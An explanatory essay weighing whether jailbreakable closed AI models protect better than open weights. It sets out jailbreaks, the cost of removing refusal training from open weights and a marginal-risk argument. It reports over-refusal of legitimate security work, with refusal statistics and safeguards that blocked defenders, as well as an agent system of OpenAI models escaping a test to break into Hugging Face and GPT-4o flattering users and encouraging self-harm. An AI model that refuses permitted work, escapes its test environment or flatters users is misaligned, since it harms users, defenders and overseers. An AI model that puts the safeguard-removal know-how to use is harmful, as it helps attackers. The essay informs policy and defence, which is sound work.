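# Do Closed AI Models That Can Be Jailbroken Protect Better Than Open Weights?

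## What can a provider do with a closed model that it cannot do with open weights?

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, only through a service its provider controls.

Developers of closed and open-weight models usually add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Experts have got past the safeguards of almost every closed model they have tested, and some people conclude that keeping a model closed protects the public little better than publishing its weights. Whether that follows depends on what a provider can still do after someone gets past a safeguard, and on what the same person could have done with a downloaded copy.

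### Weights and what downloading them allows

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. They largely determine what the model produces for a given input. Training, the long process of adjusting these numbers, is the expensive part. The report puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who has them needs only enough computing power to run the finished model.

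A person who downloads the weights can run the model without sending data to anyone, which matters to a hospital with patient records. They can also study the model's inner workings, fine-tune it, and share the altered copy. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples they choose, perhaps to improve its grasp of a minority language. Most developers who publish weights don't release their training data and code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source".

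Many developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence is a weak safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though Meta's terms prohibited military use.

The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.AI. They argue that the risk of misuse at the frontier therefore comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But smaller users can rent the hardware. A downloaded model may run on a personal computer, on a general cloud service or on a platform that specialises in hosting models, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal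 Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A specialised platform knows which models it is running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. By default, though, the developer sees nothing in any of the three cases, and a user who wants to avoid notice can choose the personal computer.

### The safeguards a request meets

A closed model runs on the provider's computers, which receive the user's request and send back only the reply, so the provider keeps the weights. Because every exchange passes through its computers, the provider can act before a request, during it and long afterwards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that the developers of leading closed models often combine training, automated filters and enforcement of usage rules. Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for protecting a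 system with several independent layers, so that if one fails the others still work.

The table lists the layers in the order a request reaches them. A classifier here is a separate automated check that reads requests, replies or the model's internal signals and blocks harmful exchanges.

| Layer | What the provider of a closed model does | When someone runs the weights on their own hardware |
|---|---|---|
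| Account check | Checks who the customer is before granting access | Gone: nobody needs an account |
| Input classifier | Screens the request and may block it | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself, before release, to decline harmful requests | Comes with the download, but the user can remove it |
| Output classifier | Screens the reply before the user sees it | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
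| Review of logs | Searches past exchanges for signs of abuse | Gone: the provider has no logs |
| Ban | Closes the abuser's account | Gone: there is no account to close |
| Patch | Changes the model or its classifiers for all users at once | The provider can publish a new version, but old copies go on working |

Refusal training is the only one of the seven safeguards that is part of the weights, and a user can remove it cheaply. A developer may publish classifiers alongside the model, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable for honest users, but anyone who controls the computer can switch them off. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this protection remains when the weights are released. But providers of closed models can do the same, so filtering does not narrow the gap between the two kinds of release.

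Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row of the table with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and users were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. According to Bengio and colleagues, such removal is a real barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

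The middle column of the table lists what a closed provider can do, but providers differ a good deal in how much of it they do. Some let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which removes part of its advantage over open weights. Every layer of protection depends on the weights staying secret, because a thief would have the same kind of files as someone who downloaded an open-weight model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

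### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Suppose a publisher of crime novels runs a chatbot that discusses its books but must never reveal who the murderer is. A wording that makes the chatbot name the murderer in one particular novel is a one-off jailbreak, a method that works on a single request or a narrow set of requests. A wording that works for most of the catalogue is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Hiring people to look for such wordings before launch would be red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses.

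Testers decide for themselves how many requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal, and their standards vary. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, government testers timed how long experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak only if the forbidden information it extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. That is a demanding standard, and a jailbreak called universal under a lower one may be considerably less effective.

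Suppose the publisher had released the chatbot with open weights. Instead of searching for clever wording, the reader could fine-tune their copy to name murderers and give it to friends without the publisher finding out. With the closed chatbot, the reader who found the wording has got past the refusal training and any classifiers, but the publisher still has an account name and a record of the conversation. It may notice the trick, close the account and change the chatbot for everybody, or it may notice nothing.

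A successful jailbreak is direct evidence about the input classifier, refusal training and output classifier, which act during an exchange. It is weaker evidence about account checks, log review, bans and patches. But wording that fools a live classifier may also fool a later review of the logs, and logs only help a provider that reviews them.

### Marginal risk and the debate of 2023–24

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, if a fan site already lists the murderer in every mystery in a catalogue, a chatbot that reveals them does little harm. The term "marginal risk" became central to the argument over open models in 2023 and 2024, although the argument is older.

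In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 models in stages between February and November, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Stability AI published its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Users easily bypassed its filter against sexual images, and fake pornography of real people spread. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Somebody leaked them within days or weeks, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain.

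Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, were among those who described how releasing such models openly could help attackers, for example with malicious software. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), a group centred on Stanford and Princeton, wrote in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical question was the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or older technology, and that evidence on it was still quite limited.

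Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues turned the question into a six-step procedure. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, presents evidence of added risk, judges how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions made. The team compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six of them incomplete. It criticised Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks for not considering what attackers could already get from closed models by jailbreaking or fine-tuning them. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer, and asked analysts to examine how good the defences of those releases are.

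In the first of their two worked examples, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk of open models considerable, because closed providers could enforce limits that users of open models easily circumvented. In the second, automated searches for software flaws, they judged it low. A provider watching its logs often couldn't tell a criminal from a security engineer, since both ask for the same thing, so keeping the model closed helps less. That second judgment reflects the models of its time, as the UK AI Security Institute did not record a model completing any expert-level cyber tasks until 2025. The reasoning about logs still holds, and it suggests that the advantage of a closed model varies with the kind of harm.

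The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used the same standard. It considered the marginal risks of open models, meaning the risks they add relative to baselines that include closed models. In July 2024, it recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them (NTIA, 2024).

One known weakness of the concept is that each release may add only a little to what the last one made possible, yet a run of such additions can greatly increase total risk, as Bengio and colleagues caution. The result also depends on the baseline. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, so comparing today's leading closed and open models mixes differences in ability with differences in access. A cleaner comparison would hold the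 model fixed and vary only whether its weights are released. Nobody can observe both releases of one model at the same time, so the evidence has to be pieced together from tests of different models. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of openness to research, privacy and competition, which a decision about release would have to weigh.

### What "better protection" could mean

One could judge how well a closed release protects by how many people can get harmful help from it, or by the money, time, skill and risk of detection involved in getting that help. The two measures often move together, but not always. An expert may spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then post it online, where a beginner can use it in minutes. Similarly, Tse and colleagues note that one person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can pass the result to a great many others. But the provider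 of a closed model can patch the jailbreak, whereas no one can recall the stripped copy.

Safeguards on a closed model may also protect by delaying misuse. The cost of building a model of any given ability has historically fallen fast, so a dangerous capability that only the most advanced models have this year is likely to appear later in cheaper models with weaker safeguards or none. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay malicious users' cheap access to the capability. The time between a dangerous capability becoming known and becoming cheaply available to these users is called the adaptation buffer. Its value depends on what defenders do with it, such as repairing vulnerable software or strengthening public-health defences.

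Finally, a closed release may raise the chance that someone catches the attacker. A person who tries to jailbreak a closed service leaves a record of attempts, including failed ones, under a real or false account, while someone working on a downloaded copy can fail repeatedly in private. This advantage could survive even if every closed model were easy to jailbreak, provided that the provider checks the record and can connect it to a person.

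## Why do some people say closed safeguards add little?

A record of failed jailbreak attempts protects nobody if the attacker eventually succeeds and the provider never reads the record. People who think closed safeguards add little usually start from that success. Few of them set out their reasoning in full, but a complete version runs like this:

1. Skilled people can jailbreak every closed model.
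2. Jailbreaks are cheap.
3. A jailbroken model is as useful to an attacker as the same model with no safeguards.
4. Working methods spread.
5. So closing a model stops only people who were not serious about causing harm.

The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. All four premises are empirical, so evidence could refute any of them.

### What would refute each premise

If a closed model resisted jailbreaking by well-paid experts for years, that would be evidence against premise 1. A sceptic could still answer that the experts needed another month, so in practice the question becomes how much effort a jailbreak takes. Providers do not dispute the premise. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "all models can be jailbroken".

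The word "cheap" in premise 2 needs a comparison. The premise fails if most would-be attackers cannot meet the attacker cost (money, time, skill and the risk of detection), or if that cost far exceeds the cost of stripping the safeguards from the same model's weights. The premise looked secure in January 2024, when Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that ten training examples and less than $0.20 had compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, that attack altered the model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service instead of using a clever input, and a provider can avoid it by not selling fine-tuning. The research organisation FAR.AI has since measured the cost of jailbreaking each of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), so nobody now has to assume a single cost for all closed models.

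A researcher could test premise 3 by giving the same harmful tasks to a model with its safeguards removed and to the same model jailbroken. If the jailbroken version did any worse, that would count against the premise. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes jailbreaks that preserve a model's abilities as uncommon.

Premise 4 fails if the people who find jailbreaks keep them private, or if providers disable the methods before many others can use them. Premise 4 also makes the argument less dependent on premise 2, because even if jailbreaks are hard to find, the argument can still hold as long as experts post the ones they discover.

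The conclusion that closing a model stops only unserious attackers is weak if a serious attacker is defined as anyone who gets past the safeguards. It is then true by definition and gives no evidence about how well the safeguards work. The conclusion needs a separate test of seriousness, such as whether the person intended to cause harm and would have acted on the model's help.

### Who makes the argument

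*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that it is not clear that closed models are definitely safer, because they can also be jailbroken. It acknowledges that several studies found fewer safety problems in closed models, but argues that the gap should narrow as attacks get stronger and open safeguards improve. It also notes that some closed models run on a customer's own premises, for instance inside a government, where the developer cannot always cut off access.

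Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, made a blunter version of this argument on social media in April 2026. Bloomberg had just reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Delangue (2026) called limited releases "a business model" rather than a safety policy, and thought they gave a false impression of control, especially in cybersecurity. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, though that doesn't make him wrong. The Mythos episode was a failure of access control, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

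The best-known recent document in this debate is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July. The signatories wrote that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", because such models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They wanted policymakers to stop assuming that closed systems are safer by default. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies eventually signed it, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

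This is a weaker claim than the five-step argument. The signatories did not mention jailbreaks or estimate how much closed safeguards achieve, and they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia similarly said that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but a risk present in both kinds of release can still be many times larger in one.

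The most principled version of this argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk procedure, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. It applies even to models that cannot be jailbroken. A phishing email, for example, tricks someone into opening a harmful link. Its text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model is never shown. A model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. The useful defences are the scanners and blocklists that catch bad links, and these work equally well whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that if most defences sit outside the model, there might not be a big difference between open and closed release.

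Better refusal training or more accurate classifiers cannot answer this version of the argument, because the attacker never asks for anything that looks forbidden. But it covers only misuse that can be split into innocent-looking requests. Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

### The burden on honest users

A second complaint, often made alongside the first, is that safeguards produce false positives, meaning they block harmless requests. If attackers can get around closed safeguards but honest users cannot, the safeguards may hurt the people they are meant to help.

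Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask about the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, yet the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer to make it harder to break into) and none about reading logs. They also refused students who said they were authorised defenders more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%), possibly because attackers often make the same claim.

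Campbell and colleagues found that Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. They tested models from 2024 and counted vague answers as refusals. Open models can be overcautious too, but their users can remove the caution. The researchers also wrote that the burden falls on defenders because attackers can use jailbreaks. They did not test any attackers, so their claim about attackers relies on premises that are in dispute.

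In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's computers. When the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models through commercial services, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng cites the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

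The Hugging Face intrusion is good evidence that closed safeguards can hinder defenders, but not that jailbreaks defeat those safeguards, because the intruder turned out to be a set of OpenAI's own models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Providers accept that safeguards hinder some legitimate work. After a jailbreak of its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that it says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company deliberately blocks some benign requests as a "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do routine coding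 and debugging every day. Attackers, meanwhile, carry on with other models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, also warned that every refusal slows a defender down. Yet Moussouris would keep some safeguards and drop those most likely to hinder defenders, and Ng also thinks models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

Whether open weights would help defenders more than attackers is a separate dispute. Amodei doubted it in a reply to the open letter that Anthropic published. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI made the same point about computer security in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), since a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital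 cannot. The complaint about false positives concerns the burden on honest users, which might be too great even if closed safeguards stop many attackers.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The fact that experts can jailbreak closed models does not by itself show that their safeguards add little, because it leaves open how many other people can jailbreak them. Similarly, a lock that a burglar can pick still affects who gets into the house, how long it takes and how likely a neighbour is to notice.

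In the debate over Fable 5, people drew conflicting conclusions from premise 1. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of the jailbreak. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from AI Village, a group that runs public red-teaming events, accepted that determined attackers can jailbreak any model and concluded that the government should not demand perfect resistance. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson treated the same fact as the problem with releasing such models to the public at all. Advocates of open weights use it to argue that openness is not clearly worse. Each conclusion must therefore depend on something besides premise 1.

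The case against closed safeguards depends on premises 2 to 4. If jailbreaks are expensive and stay private, few people can use them. If a jailbroken model has lost much of its ability, it is less useful to those who do. Jailbreaks also differ widely in what they unlock. According to Anthropic, the one that prompted the order exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

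A scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards grades a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is not scored further. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a provider's draft, but its categories are more useful for judging the argument than a count of successful jailbreaks.

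The reply that safeguards protect by making misuse harder also has official support, though without a figure for how much harder. In *Public Safety* (2024), NTIA accepted that people can get round the safeguards of closed models, but judged that access to the weights makes this easier. It said the difference in risk between jailbreaking a future closed model and modifying an open one was unclear. That difference can also change, because developers can test and improve safeguards between releases, according to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy.

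### The unskilled many and the skilled few

Defenders of closed models also reply that most would-be misusers are unskilled or impatient. The NTIA noted that some people who want dangerous information cannot jailbreak a closed model to get it. The writer Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, looked at Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by people not acting for a state and found that the median number of deaths was zero. This offers some indirect support, since people who fail at the attack may well fail at the jailbreak too. But that is only a guess, because laboratory skill differs from skill with chatbots, and an attacker who finds a posted method (premise 4) would need little skill with chatbots.

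Critics reply that the few people who would do the most harm are skilled and patient. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could download it, and keeping it closed stops 990 of them. If each person would have done equal harm, closing the model prevents 99% of the harm. If the remaining ten would have caused 80% of it, closing the model prevents only 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why counting the people a safeguard stops can overstate how much harm it prevents. Alexander raises the related worry that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the first serious attempt might come only after models have become extremely helpful.

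The five-step argument leaves out the provider's power to watch, ban and patch after a jailbreak succeeds. Even if premises 1 to 4 were all true, the conclusion would need a further premise, that these measures achieve little. In the same example, if the provider caught five of the ten skilled attackers before they did any harm, the share prevented would rise from 20% to 60%.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted safeguards inside models, but they thought monitoring users' accounts was a notable potential advantage of closed release. A reviewer who looks at hundreds of requests from one account has far more information than a filter that judges one request at a time, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor added that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

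Skilled attackers are the most able to hide, and a patient one can keep a working jailbreak private. The provider can then patch it only if it spots the jailbreak in its own logs or a tester happens to find and report it. If one provider shuts an attacker out, the attacker may also switch to another model.

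## How easily can safeguards be removed from open weights?

An attacker banned by a closed provider can turn to an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off. How much that helps the attacker depends on what safeguards the model comes with and how hard they are to remove.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, is a convenient example because Z.ai described its safeguards publicly. At the launch in August 2026, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring at no cost and without any skill.

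Removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs as much as undoing its refusal training, and the attacker must also pay to run the model.

### How much the weights refuse to begin with

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

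The difference is large, but it comes from two models by two developers. A developer could train an open-weight model to refuse more, and a closed provider could train one that refuses just as little. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals also obstructed a safety organisation's legitimate tests, another case of safeguards burdening honest users.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result for the same open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the tests did not include Z.ai's hosted checks. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw,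 without any openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

The two sets of results agree if SaferAI phrased its cyber tasks as neutrally as the exploit tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to be trained to refuse when a user states bad intentions, which an attacker can leave out.

CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers used only prompts. Someone who has the weights can also change them.

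### The price of removing refusals

The most detailed public figures on removing safeguards from open weights come from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards in place. In *Open weights, no brakes*, the blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) listed the results for each approach, which Anthropic tried 50 times each. Using only an ordinary prompt worked 64% of the time, an approach that required control over how the model runs worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time.

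The 64% reflects weak refusal training, which would be a problem for GLM-5.3 even if Z.ai had never published the weights, although hosted screening might then have caught some of the attempts. Control over the model accounts for the rise from 64% to 100%. Anthropic allows neither kind of control over Claude through its service, so an attacker can only use prompts, and the prompt that worked on GLM-5.3 did not work on Claude.

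Anthropic's team altered GLM-5.3's weights using about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400. The share of clearly harmful requests the model refused fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in its scores on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team with practice would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200.

The difference between $4,400 and $1,200 is a rough estimate of what experience saves. It is probably too low for a beginner, since Anthropic employs specialists and a newcomer might spend far more or fail. But a beginner can use a copy that someone else has modified. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. If a thousand people used one copy that cost $4,400 to modify, removing the safeguards would have cost $4.40 per person.

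Anthropic's framing deserves some suspicion because, as Vonk notes, the company sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival. But Anthropic isn't the only source for the finding that safeguards can be removed cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, had already concluded that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained-in refusals.

There is some reason to think that an attacker who alters a model's weights ends up with a better tool than one who relies on a borrowed jailbreak. This bears on one premise of the case against closed safeguards, that a jailbroken model is as useful to an attacker as the same model with no safeguards. In the tests on GLM-5.2, the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in answers to malicious cyber requests, while Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 showed no detectable loss on Anthropic's science questions. The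 evidence isn't conclusive, because the two tests used different models and measured different things, and a skilled expert's private jailbreak may reduce detail less than a public one.

### Hardware, setup and rented access

An attacker still has to run the model, and the strongest open-weight models are very large. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 need data-centre hardware.

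People who know what they are doing can rent the hardware they need. CAISI's procedure gives an idea of the work involved. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, installed a compressed version on rented data-centre chips, and then reproduced some of Z.ai's published test scores to check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had damaged the model. A criminal could skip that last step, but might then unknowingly use a model that gives worse answers.

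Many attackers would find it easier to pay a company that already runs the model. Several providers were offering GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release, according to Louie in *TAI #210*. Z.ai's own service charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. At such prices, running costs can be very low. In one Anthropic session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Vonk estimates that session would cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

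A hosted open-weight model gives an attacker less freedom than a downloaded one. If the host runs the original weights, the refusal training is still there. The host can also add classifiers, keep logs and close accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. Not all hosts do so, and CAISI warned that tests run through such services might give different results from its own, especially on safeguards. Some hosts advertise the absence of safeguards. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that one service offers open models with the refusals already removed for that price.

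A subscriber to a service like that needs no hardware or skill but gives up some privacy, because the requests and the payment pass through somebody else's business. An attacker worried about the police might therefore prefer to rent computing power and run an altered copy themselves, which costs more and requires more technical knowledge. Because the cheapest way to misuse an open-weight model is not the most private, it is misleading to quote a single price for misuse.

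### Expert time, open against closed

Comparing open and closed models by cost is awkward because the costs fall in different places. The UK AI Security Institute instead measured how long its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak, and found that this took much less time for open-weight models than for well-defended closed models.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, gave a talk in December 2025. FAR.AI's written summary of the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*), but Davies did not give that ratio in the talk. He said the institute had seen "much, much less progress" in safeguards when attackers can manipulate the weights directly, and he called attack time a "pretty rough metric". The figure of 15 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

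The comparison also depends heavily on which closed model is used. The institute found that open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from less careful providers. They also took about as long as well-defended closed models did on requests outside the most protected subjects. Davies mentioned some closed models that took about five hours to break and others that took about 30 minutes. If the one-fifteenth ratio refers to the best-defended models, an open model would take about 20 minutes, only slightly less than the weaker closed models.

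The sceptics are right that a closed model resists experts about as badly as open weights do if its provider has invested little in safeguards. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and money that developers put into building, testing and deploying them.

The comparison of how long experts take to get past the safeguards leaves out what an open-weight attacker pays for computing, which makes open models look slightly easier to misuse than they are. It also leaves out that a provider can patch a closed model after the experts succeed, which probably matters more.

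The gap may be wider for novices than for experts. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than its own staff to develop a new attack on a well-defended closed model. With an open model, the novice can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

### Can protection be built into the weights?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it trains a model not to output harmful knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Researchers have tried two main ways of making protection last after release. One is tamper resistance, training a model so that later changes to its weights don't restore harmful abilities. The other is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it in the first place.

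Attempts to make safeguards resistant to tampering have had discouraging results. A common method is to simulate attacks on the weights during training and adjust the model until those attacks stop working. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that safeguards built this way survived long runs of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack setup could defeat the protection, and warned that such defences can easily look more durable than they are. These defences are hard to build because the developer has to anticipate every attack before release, while attackers have unlimited time afterwards to find one the developer missed.

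Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the data. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

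The models in that experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has more than a hundred times as many. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the related science it did learn. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. The UK AI Security Institute said that the evidence for filtering was early and that it was unclear how targeted and effective the technique could be in practice.

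Filtering training data probably suits biology better than computer security. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a model that is good at most of what its customers want. Removing knowledge of software flaws would make the model worse at programming, because fixing a flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it. This is a problem for open-weight developers, since the strongest recent concerns about their models have been about hacking.

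GLM-5.3 shows roughly how far efforts to safeguard open weights had progressed by the autumn of 2026. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after the launch to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Anthropic nevertheless described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, because whatever Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks turned out to be removable. The delay may have helped more than the strengthening, because Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and nobody outside the company had a copy to alter until it published the weights.

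## Why does it matter whether a jailbreak is universal?

Someone with an altered copy of GLM-5.3 can expect it to answer nearly every harmful question they ask. A person who jailbreaks a closed model may get that much help, or only a single answer. How much help they need depends on the harm they intend.

### Harm that takes many answers

A one-off jailbreak is enough for a reader who wants one murderer's name from the crime-novel chatbot, or for someone who wants one abusive message. Occasionally, a single answer could do great damage. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that works on only one software flaw gets no points for breadth, but assessors can raise its overall grade if the flaw is new, hard to find and in widely used software.

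Most of the misuse that worries governments requires many answers, and a failure in one can spoil the rest. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the example of manufacturing illegal substances at scale. They argue that a non-expert could not check the answers and so would need them to be reliably correct. The model would also have to give specific, detailed help with the vast majority of the questions that came up. A universal jailbreak, as they define it, meets all of these conditions, so it effectively turns the model into a version without safeguards.

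Laboratory tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the idea that the answers depend on one another. The institute scores a written laboratory protocol as infeasible if an essential component is missing. In its internal studies, novices who consulted a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed, although this may be because more diligent novices asked more questions. Providers design their defences with this in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps", and the company tries to place barriers throughout the chain, so that an attacker who gets one answer still has to get the next.

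### The arithmetic of 20 steps

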